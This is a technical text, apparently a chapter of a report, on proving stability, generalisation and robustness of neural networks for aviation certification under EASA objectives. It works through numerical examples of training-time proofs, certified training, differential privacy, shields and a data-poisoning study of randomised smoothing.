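Suppose 51 sub-models vote 41 to 10 for "worn". In the worst case, 15 insertions or deletions switch 15 of the 41 votes, and "worn" still wins 26 to 25. A sixteenth change could reverse the result. Replacing a point counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so the same vote withstands only seven replacements. For a numerical estimate such as remaining life, the median could take the place of the vote. If 15 of 51 estimates change arbitrarily, the new median still lies between the 11th and 41st of the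 old estimates in ascending order.

The argument doesn't require limits on gradients and works for any reproducible training method, regardless of how large the sub-models are or how long they train. Sosnin and colleagues compared it with AGT for flipped labels on MNIST and found no setting in which AGT gave the better guarantee. AGT beat randomised smoothing, a method for linear models, but only when few labels were flipped.

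The votes came from 3,000 sub-models. In the later comparison by Sosnin and colleagues, training them took about 20 hours, while AGT took a few seconds. Splitting 60,000 images evenly gives each sub-model only 20. That can be enough for digits, which are easy to recognise after some preparation, but a sub-model trained on 20 bearing histories would probably perform poorly on rare faults. The proof also covers only the voting system, so it guarantees nothing about a single network that a manufacturer might want to deploy.

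### What LM-11 asks beyond the data

EASA anticipates evidence about six sources of variation under LM-11. The training-time proofs handle half of them directly.

| Source of variation | Coverage by AGT and the exact program |
|---|---|
| Replaced data points | Up to k replacements |
| Noise | Limited changes to the inputs of up to k points |
| Labelling errors | Limited changes to the labels of up to k points |
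| Random starting values | Fixed by assumption |
| Optimisation method | Fixed by assumption |
| Settings such as the learning rate | Fixed by assumption |

Both methods also fix the order of the data. Sosnin and colleagues state that AGT could relax these assumptions, but this would take more computation and give looser limits. In the worked example, if θ may start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the true width after three steps rises only from 0.0875 to 0.1125, because each training step shrinks the initial uncertainty. The interval width rises from 0.24 to 0.91, because the interval calculation magnifies that uncertainty at every step.

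A box around a network's parameters is also unsuitable for this purpose. Two runs may learn the same function with two neurons swapped, so that one has weights 3 and −1 and the other has −1 and 3. Any box that contains both also contains the network with weights 3 and 3, which may behave quite differently. A proof over random starting values would therefore have to compare outputs instead of parameters.

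The order of the data is easier to deal with. If every step uses all the data, as in the MNIST experiment, order makes no difference. Otherwise AGT can take the extreme gradients over the whole data set instead of over one batch, which again gives a sound but looser bound. Engineers can repeat the proof for each choice of optimisation method and settings. Ten seeds, three methods and four learning rates make 120 proofs, which is feasible with AGT but covers only those combinations.

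An applicant would also have to justify k. AGT assumes an adversary who knows everything about the training run and picks the most damaging points, while LM-11 is mainly about ordinary mistakes. If an audit suggests that 1% of labels are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a batch of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, and more than 150 would be extremely unlikely. Setting k = 150 then covers each batch with high probability, but the guarantee is no longer absolute. But mistakes are often not independent. One badly calibrated gauge can spoil every measurement from a workshop, and k has to be large enough to cover all of them.

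How much the fixed seed matters depends on what the applicant wants to show. The network used in flight comes from one run with a known seed, and a proof for that run can show whether a few bad records could have made that network very different. If the manufacturer retrains every year on new data with a new seed, the old proof does not apply to next year's network. EASA expects research projects and industry standards to complete its list of anticipated means of compliance, so it is still open which of these questions an LM-11 analysis has to address.

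## Does a stable learning algorithm guarantee performance on new data?

EASA lists the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11) and the generalisation bound (LM-14) as separate objectives, but learning theory connects them. If replacing any one training point barely changes the model, the model can't have memorised its training points, so its error on them should be close to its error on new data. Stability limits only the gap between those two errors, so developers also need a low training error.

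### Uniform stability and the expected gap

The standard definition goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Let A_S be the model that an algorithm produces from a training set S, and ℓ(A_S, z) its loss on a data point z. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant γ if

|ℓ(A_S, z) − ℓ(A_S′, z)| ≤ γ

for every training set S, every S′ that differs from S in one point, and every z. In this common version S′ replaces a point of S, whereas Bousquet and Elisseeff removed one.

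Memorising badly violates the condition. If an estimator only stores its training pairs and returns 0% for all other readings, replacing the pair (4, 40%) lowers its estimate at a reading of 4 from 40% to 0%.

The proof that γ limits the expected gap takes only a few lines. Draw n training points and one spare point z′ independently from the same source. The expected loss of A_S on z′ is the expected error on new data, because training never used z′. Now put z′ into the training set in place of the i-th point, and train again to get A_S′. Since all the points come from the same source, the expected loss of A_S′ on z′ equals the expected loss of A_S on its own i-th training point. Averaging over all n positions gives the expected training error, so

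expected gap = average over i of the expected value of ℓ(A_S, z′) − ℓ(A_S′, z′) ≤ γ

The last step holds because each difference compares two models on the same point z′, and their training sets differ in one point.

This argument holds for a model of any size, but it requires independent readings. If 10,000 readings come from only ten bearings, a spare reading from an eleventh bearing is not interchangeable with the training readings. The effective value of n is then closer to ten.

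### A constant for gradient descent

To use the theorem, somebody has to find γ. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, did so for stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one randomly chosen training point. They assumed that the loss, as a function of the parameters, has three properties:

- It is convex, so a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph.
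- It changes by at most L when the parameters move by a distance of 1.
- It is smooth, so its gradient changes by at most β over the same distance.

If no step size η exceeds 2/β, then

γ ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of all step sizes)

This follows from comparing two runs of the algorithm on data sets that differ in one point, with the points chosen in the same order. When both runs use a point they share, convexity ensures that the step doesn't move the runs further apart. A step uses the point that differs with probability 1/n, and each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected distance of at most 2L/n times the sum of the step sizes, and the loss differs by at most L times that distance.

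With L = 1, n = 10,000 and 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the step sizes add up to 10 and γ is at most 0.002. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected gap is therefore at most 0.2% of the range. Longer training weakens the guarantee, and 100,000 steps would raise this limit to 20%.

Hardt and colleagues prove that if a penalty on large parameters makes the loss curve upwards at a rate of at least λ everywhere, then γ is at most 2L²/(λn), however long training lasts. A stronger penalty makes the algorithm more stable but also pulls the parameters towards zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that an algorithm that is stable in their sense must make a significant number of training errors.

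### From the average to one trained model

A manufacturer has one training set, and it may be an unlucky one. The expected gap averages over all the training sets that the source could have produced. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore also proved a bound that holds with a chosen probability. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, it is

gap ≤ 2β + (4nβ + 1) · √(ln 20 / 2n)

where β is now their stability constant for removing a point. Putting in 0.002 and n = 10,000 gives 0.004 + 81 × 0.01224, or about 0.995. The gap can't exceed 1 in any case, so the bound says almost nothing.

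This calculation is a little unfair, because the 0.002 refers to replacing a point. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, give the corresponding formula for replacement:

gap ≤ γ · (1 + √(2n ln 20)) + √(ln 20 / 2n)

The result is 0.50, so a model with 3% training error would be guaranteed at most 53% error on new data, which is still useless. The bound is this loose because the factor √n multiplies γ by 100 here. Both formulas also assume a fixed order of the data, whereas the 0.002 is an average over random orders.

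Later work removed that factor. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) replaced γ√n with √γ. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2019) then replaced √γ with γ times two factors that grow with the logarithm of n. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) removed one of these two factors, and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026) removed the other.

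A bound that scales better with n can still be worse for a given n. The newest bound has explicit constants, including a factor of 33, and for the worked example it gives about 0.60 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.50 from the old formula. It is better with more data. For a million points and the same 1,000 steps, γ falls to 0.00002, and the old formula gives 0.050 while the new one gives 0.012. But those 1,000 steps would use at most one in a thousand of the points.

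Further progress on these bounds can only improve the constants. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed a stable algorithm whose gap is of order γ + 1/√n with constant probability. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, extends this to high confidence with an algorithm whose gap matches the newest bound up to a constant factor. This algorithm is contrived, with a number of input features that typically grows exponentially with n, but its existence proves that any much stronger guarantee has to use facts about the algorithm or the data beyond γ and the range of the loss.

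### Deep networks and impossible data sets

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, so in the argument above, a step can increase the distance between the two runs even when both use the same point. Each such step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηβ. With β = 1 and η = 0.01, the distance could grow by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. The intervals of Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) widen for a similar reason, since both calculations assume the worst case at every step.

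Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound for non-convex losses if the step size shrinks at least as fast as c/t, where c is a constant and t is the step number. Their proof uses the fact that the two runs are identical until they reach the point that differs between their datasets. With 10,000 points in random order, there is a 90% chance that this doesn't happen in the first 1,000 steps. The steps are therefore usually small by the time the runs diverge.

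For L = 1, c = 1 and 1,000 steps on 10,000 points, the non-convex bound is about 0.009 if β = 1 and 0.063 if β = 10. With β = 1, the convex theorem would give 0.0015 for the same steps. These figures assume a step size of 1/t, which falls to 0.001 by the thousandth step. In their experiments on small colour images, Hardt and colleagues kept the step size constant, which the non-convex theorem doesn't cover.

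If every step uses the whole data set, there is no quiet period, and they could not prove reasonable stability for non-convex losses. This makes the two approaches harder to combine, because AGT's limits are tightest when the batches are large.

Hardt and colleagues conclude from experiments that their stability bounds are pessimistic. They trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the networks' parameters grew more slowly than linearly with the number of training steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. However, uniform stability must hold for every replacement in every data set, and each such experiment tests only one.

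It also covers data sets that no real source would produce, such as 10,000 vibration readings with random wear labels. On such data, a single label can change the result. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that the stability constant must be 0 or 1 if the loss counts only right and wrong answers. Either the algorithm always returns the same classifier, or a single point in some data set turns a right answer into a wrong one.

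Their remedy is a loss that falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the score for the correct class rises from 0 to a chosen margin. If the margin is 0.5 and one training point can shift a score by at most 0.001, the loss changes by at most 0.002. This helps only if the scores are stable for every data set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns that this worst-case condition can be too strong for large non-convex models.

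### Stability by design: differential privacy

Developers can also build stability into the algorithm by adding random noise. Differential privacy is the best-known way of doing this. It is meant to stop anyone from learning much about a single person's record from the trained model. Sosnin and colleagues give the usual definition. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets A and B that differ in one point and any set of outcomes O,

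P(M(A) in O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(B) in O) + δ

Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ is negligible. If training on B has a 5% chance of producing a model that misses a certain fault, training on A has at most about a 5.5% chance. The definition does not require convexity, and it holds for every data set.

Stability follows directly. For a loss between 0 and 1, replacing one point changes the expected loss by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. For ε = 1 this formula gives 1.72 and is worthless, but the swapping proof from above yields a more useful form:

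expected error on new data ≤ e^ε · (expected training error) + δ

With an expected training error of 2%, the expected error on new data is at most 2.2% for ε = 0.1 and 5.4% for ε = 1.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy. Suppose a team wants to publish the share of worn bearings among 1,000. One bearing can change this share by 0.1 percentage points, and the standard method adds noise with an average size of 0.1/ε points. With ε = 0.1, the published share is off by one percentage point on average, or by ten points if there are only 100 bearings. DP-SGD, the usual method for training a network privately, has the same problem. At every step, it limits the size of each data point's gradient and adds noise to the sum. This makes a low training error harder to reach, and the inequality above is useful only if the training error is low.

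The guarantee also prevents the algorithm from learning much from a few examples, even when a developer would want it to, and this may be a more serious drawback for safety work. If only five of the records show a rare fault, replacing all five changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^0.5, or 1.65, when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. If training without them has a 10% chance of producing a model that recognises the fault, training with them has at most a 16.5% chance. Sosnin and colleagues mention a related risk, that private training may introduce discriminatory effects.

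### Certificates for the data at hand

Noise that protects every possible data set is often excessive for the actual one. Privacy researchers reduce the noise using smooth sensitivity, which gives less weight to data sets further from the actual one. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use this idea to derive generalisation bounds from AGT's reachable parameter sets.

AGT can prove how much replacing one point of the actual data set could change the loss. This figure alone doesn't bound the expected gap, because the actual data set may be unusually calm. They therefore also certify data sets further away. Let U_k be a proved limit on the effect of replacing one point in any data set that differs from the actual one in at most k points. A reachable set for k + 1 changes is enough to compute it. The limits are then combined into

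B = the largest value of U_k · e^(−k/√n), for k from 0 to n

With 95% confidence, the expected gap is at most 3.85·B. The factor 3.85 does not depend on n and allows for the chance that B is lower for the actual data set than for most others. That chance is limited because changing one point alters the smooth sensitivity that B is based on by a factor of at most e^(1/√n).

For example, suppose there are 500 training points and U_k = 0.001·(k + 1). The largest discounted value is 0.0086, at about 21 changes, so the bound on the expected gap is 0.033, which is 33 times the effect of replacing one point in the actual data set.

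The method does not require convexity, and it works at learning rates above the limit of 2/β in Hardt and colleagues' theorem. But it needs a finite limit M on how far the loss can vary when all the training points may change, which gradient clipping provides. Several experiments used gradients clipped to 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, so 200 steps could move each parameter by at most 1 from its starting value.

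Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on half-moons, telling odd from even digits, telling animals from vehicles, and detecting hate speech in tweets. For the last two tasks, they used a large network to supply the features and trained only a small network on top of it, usually with 16 neurons per hidden layer and 500 examples. Computing a bound from 100 values of k took 2.0 to 3.5 seconds. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other sound ones, though they loosened as layers were added. On half-moons, an older method that estimates stability numerically did not give valid bounds, because its values repeatedly fell below the true gap.

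Small data sets limit these results, and better verification can't remove that limit. The method estimates average effects on a separate validation set, which lowers the overall confidence to 90% and adds a safety margin. With 1,000 validation points and 100 values of k, that margin alone makes the bound at least 7.5% of M. With 500 validation points, as in the tweet experiments, the bound is at least 15% of M.

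The theorem also bounds only the expected gap, so the manufacturer's own model could have a larger one. The paper gives a looser bound for individual models. With 500 training points at 95% confidence, this bound is more than 55 times the largest change in loss that replacing the entire training set could cause. It falls below 0.5 only if that change is less than 0.009, and a model whose loss changes so little when all its training data is replaced has learned almost nothing from that data.

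### Bounding the error between data points

Collins's method proves error limits region by region, without relying on probability. The limits apply to the engineers' specific network, however often each input occurs in service. Generalisation bounds, by contrast, usually come from statistics and carry a confidence level, as Clavière explains.

The method needs some knowledge of the true function, which can also be a limit on its slope. Suppose true wear changes by at most 10 points per mm/s, a verifier proves that the estimate changes by at most 12, and the estimate is off by at most 1 point at every measured reading. The error at a distance d from the nearest measurement is then at most 1 + 22d. To keep the error within 6 points, every reading must be within 0.227 mm/s of a measurement, so 22 evenly spaced measurements cover the range from 0 to 10. A function of five such inputs would need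 about five million measurements. Adding data only where a proof fails reduces the number needed.

### Theorems that a computer has checked

The mismatch between removing and replacing a point changed the worked result from 0.50 to 0.995. Such slips are easy to make in a long proof. They can be caught with a proof assistant, a program that accepts a theorem only if every step follows logically from the stated definitions. In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) proved generalisation bounds in the Coq proof assistant and applied them to neural networks trained on images of handwritten characters.

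One simple bound of this type counts the models that training could possibly return. If there are H of them, then with 95% confidence the gap is at most

√( ln(20·H) / 2n )

for a loss between 0 and 1. A network with 1,000 weights of 2 bits each has 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so 10,000 training points give a bound of 0.26. With 32 bits per weight, the bound is 1.05 and worthless.

More recently, Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) used the proof assistant Lean to prove a bound on generalization error in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*. The bound depends on how well a class of models can fit random labels, rather than on the number of models, so it can be useful even when the class is infinite.

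Checking the proof by computer makes the theorem more trustworthy but does not tighten the bound of 0.26. For any one model, the theorem guarantees only that its training data came from a process that yields a gap above 0.26 at most 5% of the time. Even that depends on assumptions about the data that the proof does not establish. For example, neither Coq nor Lean can check whether 10,000 readings came from 10,000 bearings or from ten.

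## Can training be changed so that the proof succeeds?

A verifier can fail on a network that does have the property, because its limits are too loose for that network's weights. Developers can look for a stronger verifier, or they can train a network whose weights suit the verifier they have. Consider two networks for inputs from 0 to 1:

y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)  and  y = ReLU(x)

Both networks output x, but interval bound propagation limits y to between −1 and 2 for the first and between 0 and 1 for the second, so it can prove "y is at most 1.2" only for the second. Ordinary training doesn't favour either network, since they have the same loss on every data point. Certified training computes provable limits at every step and includes them in the loss, so it favours the second network.

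### Putting the proof into the loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, which is the largest loss that any allowed change to a training input can cause. Computing it exactly would take a complete verification run for every training point at every step. Two approximations take less computation. An attack searches for an allowed input with high loss, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and bound propagation computes an upper bound.

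Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered by an attack, produces networks that resist attacks but remain hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained such a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255, attacks failed on 72% of the test images. Yet a verifier given 1,000 seconds per image could not prove robustness for any of the first ten.

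Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, used interval limits instead. Their loss is

L = κ · ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, y is the correct class, and z holds the network's scores for the unaltered input. The worst-case scores ẑ combine the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for all other classes.

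Suppose a worn bearing scores 3 for "worn" and 1 for "healthy". Under the allowed sensor noise, "worn" has a lower limit of 1.5 and "healthy" an upper limit of 2. With two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Here m is 2 for the unaltered input and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 in the worst case, so the losses are 0.13 and 0.97. Weighting them equally (κ = 0.5) gives a total of 0.55. Once training brings the worst-case loss below ln 2, or 0.69, the worst-case m is positive and the proof for that bearing is complete.

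Using the full loss from the start makes training unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with κ = 1 and an allowed change of ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lower κ to 0.5 and raise ε to its target or beyond. Computing the interval limits takes about as much work as two passes through the network. Finding a good schedule can take more, since *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes training as sensitive to the schedule and notes that each new data set may need extensive experiments.

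### Why looser limits train better

Intervals are the loosest of the common limits, but tighter limits can train worse networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, found this unexpected result when they trained the same digit classifier with several kinds of limits. They measured tightness by how much each method could prove about an ordinarily trained network, so a higher score means tighter limits.

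| Limits used in training | Tightness | Test images proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals for undecided neurons only | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| Intervals, with CROWN for the last layer | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if training found the best possible weights, a strictly tighter method would do at least as well as a looser one. So when a tighter method does worse, the problem must be gradient descent, and they point to two causes.

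One is that some losses jump. For an undecided neuron with output h, whose input z lies between l and u, the version of CROWN they tested uses h ≥ 0 as its lower line if −l is at least u, and h ≥ z otherwise. With l = −1 and u = 0.99, the lower limit on h is 0. If a tiny change in a weight raises u to 1.01, the limit drops to −1. The gradient computed before the jump doesn't reflect it.

The other cause is sensitivity. The zonotope loss is continuous, but it bends sharply as the weights change, so its gradient is reliable only for very small steps. Interval losses have neither problem. Attempts to fix one property of a relaxation often made another worse.

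*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes. Mao and colleagues still describe intervals as the most effective basis for training.

### Mixing in attacks

Intervals don't capture how one neuron can cancel another, so a loss built on them penalizes networks that rely on such cancellation, even when fitting the data requires it. Newer methods reduce this effect by combining intervals with adversarial attacks.

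SABR first uses an attack to find a high-loss input, then computes interval limits only for a small box around it. If a reading of 5 mm/s may vary by 0.2 and the attack finds the highest loss at 5.15, the box might run from 5.13 to 5.17 instead of the full range from 4.8 to 5.2.

MTL-IBP computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

L = α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss)

Suppose the attack lowers the worn bearing's score for "worn" to 2.2 and raises its score for "healthy" to 1.5, which gives a loss of 0.40. The true worst-case loss is between 0.40 and 0.97. With α = 0.1, the combined loss is 0.46.

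Neither the SABR loss nor the MTL-IBP loss is a sound upper limit, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. Training with them only encourages robustness, and the guarantee comes from a verifier that checks the finished network. Among the networks that Mao and colleagues trained for small input changes, those with the loosest interval limits had the highest certified accuracy, presumably because a complete verifier could make up for the looseness.

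### The price in accuracy

Two figures describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy here is the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change to the image alters the correct answer. (For proofs about training data, the same term referred to changes in that data.)

Published comparisons used to favour the newest method, because researchers tuned it more carefully than the older ones. Mao and colleagues reran the methods in one program with systematic tuning, and much of the newer methods' advantage disappeared when the allowed changes were large. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tried 300 settings for each method on each benchmark and compared the whole range of trade-offs between the two accuracies.

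The table shows their settings with the highest certified accuracy for plain intervals and for MTL-IBP. The figures for ordinary training come from Mao and colleagues, who used the same network design. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, which explains why the figures are low even for ordinary training.

| Images | Allowed change per value | Ordinary training, clean | Intervals, clean / certified | MTL-IBP, clean / certified |
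|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 99.5% | 98.5% / 94.0% | 98.7% / 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | 69.2% / 56.0% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | 32.1% / 21.6% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

On digits, training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller change, MTL-IBP raises the error on unaltered images from 8.7% to 20.1%. Different settings slightly shift the balance between clean and certified accuracy, and SABR reached 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified. With a change of 8/255, the network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images, and the verifier proves robustness for only about a third of all images. Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.0% in 2018, so certified accuracy has risen by little more than three points in eight years.

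Even these figures are too favourable, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the same test images on which they report results, as is common in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with separate images for tuning, the trade-offs were almost always worse.

Certified training reduces the computation needed for proofs. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best CIFAR-10 trade-offs unchanged. One reason is that fewer neurons switch between on and off within the allowed range, so the verifier has fewer cases to check. For digits with an allowed change of 0.1, Mao and colleagues found about a third as many switching neurons after interval training as after adversarial training.

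The methods also fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six methods for a change of 0.3, and on 452 of the 10,000 test images, none of the six classifiers could be certified. If the failures had been independent, at least one classifier would have been certified on practically every image. Certified training helped with most of 15 kinds of image corruption absent from the training data, but not with altered brightness.

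### Set-based training

For models that output numbers instead of classes, developers can train for a narrow output range. Set-based training passes a zonotope through the network and adds the width of the output set to the loss. If the output set is 50 + 3e₁ − e₂, with e₁ and e₂ each between −1 and 1, its half-width is 4. Training lowers this number along with the ordinary error.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on a simulated robot arm that puts a bowl in a drawer and closes the drawer. The arm's policy is a network that turns camera images into movements. The movements should hardly change if the camera turns by up to 1° or shifts by up to 1 mm along each axis.

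Sets become too wide to be useful as they pass through a large image network. The researchers therefore froze the image network, compressed its output to 32 numbers, and applied set-based training only to the small network that takes those numbers as input. They compared the result with three controls that started from the same network.

For each version, they divided the proved half-width of the output by the largest deviation that an attack found within the same input set. A ratio near 1 would mean a tight proof. The last column gives a limit on how much the camera's displacement changes the movements. This limit holds with at least 99% probability for a new run.

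| Training | Proved width / strongest attack (median) | 99% limit on deviation (median of three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Set-based | 16.38 | 0.111 |
| Imitation only | 933 | 0.191 |
| Consistency across camera positions | 935 | 0.201 |
| Adversarial | 1,224 | 0.138 |

Adversarial training came fairly close to set-based training in the last column, but its proofs were far looser. In all nine control networks, the median ratio was above 500. Even a ratio of 16 leaves a wide gap, because the true worst deviation could be anywhere between the attack's result and the proved width.

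The proof also starts from the 32 numbers rather than the camera. Huang and colleagues chose an input set that covered 95% of the shifts they had measured, and on new test runs it covered between 76% and 100%, depending on the seed. The guarantee from camera to movement is therefore statistical. They simulated 200 starting situations, each with a random camera displacement, and used the 199th smallest deviation as the limit. This limit holds only if the camera in service moves as they simulated.

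Training for a small width can make a network worse at its task, since a network that always gives the same output has width zero. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to all 1,024 image features instead of the 32 numbers, the best network succeeded in only half its attempts, and those trained for tighter limits never succeeded. In a wider test on ten tasks, set-based training lowered the success rate on six when the camera was undisturbed. For putting soup and sauce in a basket, the rate fell from 60% to 30%.

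### Rules and counterexamples

A loss can encode other rules too. DL2, a system from 2019, translates a logical rule into a number that is zero when the rule holds and grows with the violation:

- "a ≤ b" becomes max(a − b, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two numbers.
- "A or B" becomes their product.

Suppose the wear estimator must report at least 70% at 8 mm/s or above. If it reports 64% at 9 mm/s, the shortfall adds max(70 − 64, 0) = 6 to the loss. For a collision-avoidance network, the rule might be that at least one of two turns must score no higher than "clear of conflict". If "clear of conflict" scores 40 and the turns score 45 and 43, the violations are 5 and 3, which are multiplied to give a penalty of 15. The penalty falls to zero as soon as either turn's score drops to 40. Other translations of rules into losses use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

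Such a loss makes the model more likely to follow the rule but does not guarantee it, because training evaluates the loss only at individual inputs. Developers can obtain a guarantee by using bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the loss over the whole range from 8 to 10 mm/s. If that limit is zero, the rule holds throughout the range.

Developers can also use a verifier to choose training inputs. If the verifier finds that the estimated wear drops to 0% at 5.5 mm/s, they add that reading with its correct wear to the training data, retrain, and verify again. Retraining changes all the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply, and repairing this fault can create another at 7.3 mm/s. Nothing ensures that the cycle ends. The property is guaranteed only if the last verification run covers every requirement and succeeds.

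### Shields

In reinforcement learning, a system may try dangerous actions even during training. A shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action against a model of the surroundings and replaces any that could lead to a state where an accident is unavoidable.

Suppose a drone flies at 4 m/s towards a wall 10 metres away and can brake at 2 m/s². Stopping from a speed v then takes v²/4 metres. The learner proposes to accelerate to 5 m/s over the next second. The shield blocks this action because the drone would cover 4.5 metres and then need 6.25 metres to stop, with only 5.5 left. The shield would allow the drone to keep a steady speed, since it would then have 6 metres left and need 4 to stop.

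The network and shield together are guaranteed to be safe from the first step of training, whatever the network has learned, provided the model is right. If wet brakes provide only 1 m/s² of deceleration, the shield will allow actions that end in a crash. Removing the shield after training removes the guarantee, since the network may never have learned to brake in time without it.

### Properties that hold for any weights

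Some network designs guarantee a property whatever weights training chooses, so developers don't need a verifier to prove it. If all the weights in a ReLU network are zero or positive, its output can never fall when an input rises. Developers can enforce this by letting training adjust a number u freely for each weight and using e^u, which is always positive, as the weight. To ensure that a predicted remaining life never rises as vibration rises, they can put a minus sign in front of the output.

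This simple design excludes some monotone functions. With positive weights, a ReLU network can only become steeper as its input grows, so it can't represent wear that rises and then levels off. More flexible monotone designs include lattice models, which interpolate between values on a grid.

Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, obtain a guaranteed direction from a law of conservation. Their layer divides a fixed amount M of some resource among competing consumers by solving

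M = f + x₁·f/(K₁ + f) + x₂·f/(K₂ + f) + ...

where f is the amount left free, x is the size of each consumer, and a smaller K means a stronger attraction to the resource. With M = 10 and one consumer with x = 8 and K = 2, f is 4.47. A second, identical consumer lowers f to 2. More competition always lowers f, for any positive x and K, so the direction holds at every step of training.

The size of the effect has no such guarantee. Khodagholi and colleagues applied the layer to small RNA molecules that silence genes and compete for a limited supply of a protein. In one comparison, it predicted an occupancy of 0.71, but the measured value was 0.5.

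Other designs limit how sharply the network's output can change. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. Training can enforce this by dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor they can stretch any distance by. Multiplying the final output by 12 then gives a wear estimator that changes by at most 12 points per mm/s at any reading, so sensor noise of 0.2 mm/s can move the estimate by at most 2.4 points. This bound proves the formula in EASA's objective LM-12 for the whole operational design domain.

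The limit, called a Lipschitz bound, has to be at least as high as the true function's steepest slope, or the estimator can't match the function. The bound also doesn't show whether the estimator is accurate. Jovanović and colleagues mention one family of networks with such a bound, ℓ∞-distance nets, as competitive with certified training but with its own optimisation difficulties.

### Poisoned data can shrink the guarantee

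All these proofs concern the finished network, and an attacker who can alter the training data may be able to make that network harder to certify. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, demonstrated this for randomised smoothing. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability p and the runner-up q, then no change smaller than

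r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and r is the certified radius. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.98 and q = 0.02, the radius is 0.51. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, it is only 0.06. Because p and q are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence.

The attacker picks one class and changes its training images too slightly for people to notice, leaving the labels correct. An optimiser chooses the changes by repeatedly estimating their effect on a network trained on the altered images. Across the three training methods and the noise levels that Mehra and colleagues tested, the attack reduced the average certified radius of the chosen class by between 25% and 89%. In the worst case, the average radius for ships in CIFAR-10 fell from 0.52 to 0.06. Images designed against one training method also worked against the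 others.

The certificates are still valid after the attack, but a radius of 0.06 is a much weaker guarantee. Developers can detect the loss by measuring the radius for each class on data from a source the attacker could not reach. An older kind of poisoning cut accuracy on the attacked class from 93% to under 1% after ordinary training, but barely changed it after robustness training with added noise.

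Mehra and colleagues' formulation would also fit interval-based training, but their experiments cover only randomised smoothing. Since 2024, Abstract Gradient Training has offered proofs that cover altered training data and an altered test input together, though so far only for short training runs. The two benchmark comparisons of certified training above used unaltered training data, so their certified accuracies don't measure how much an attacker could lower them by altering that data.

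## How large a model can be verified?

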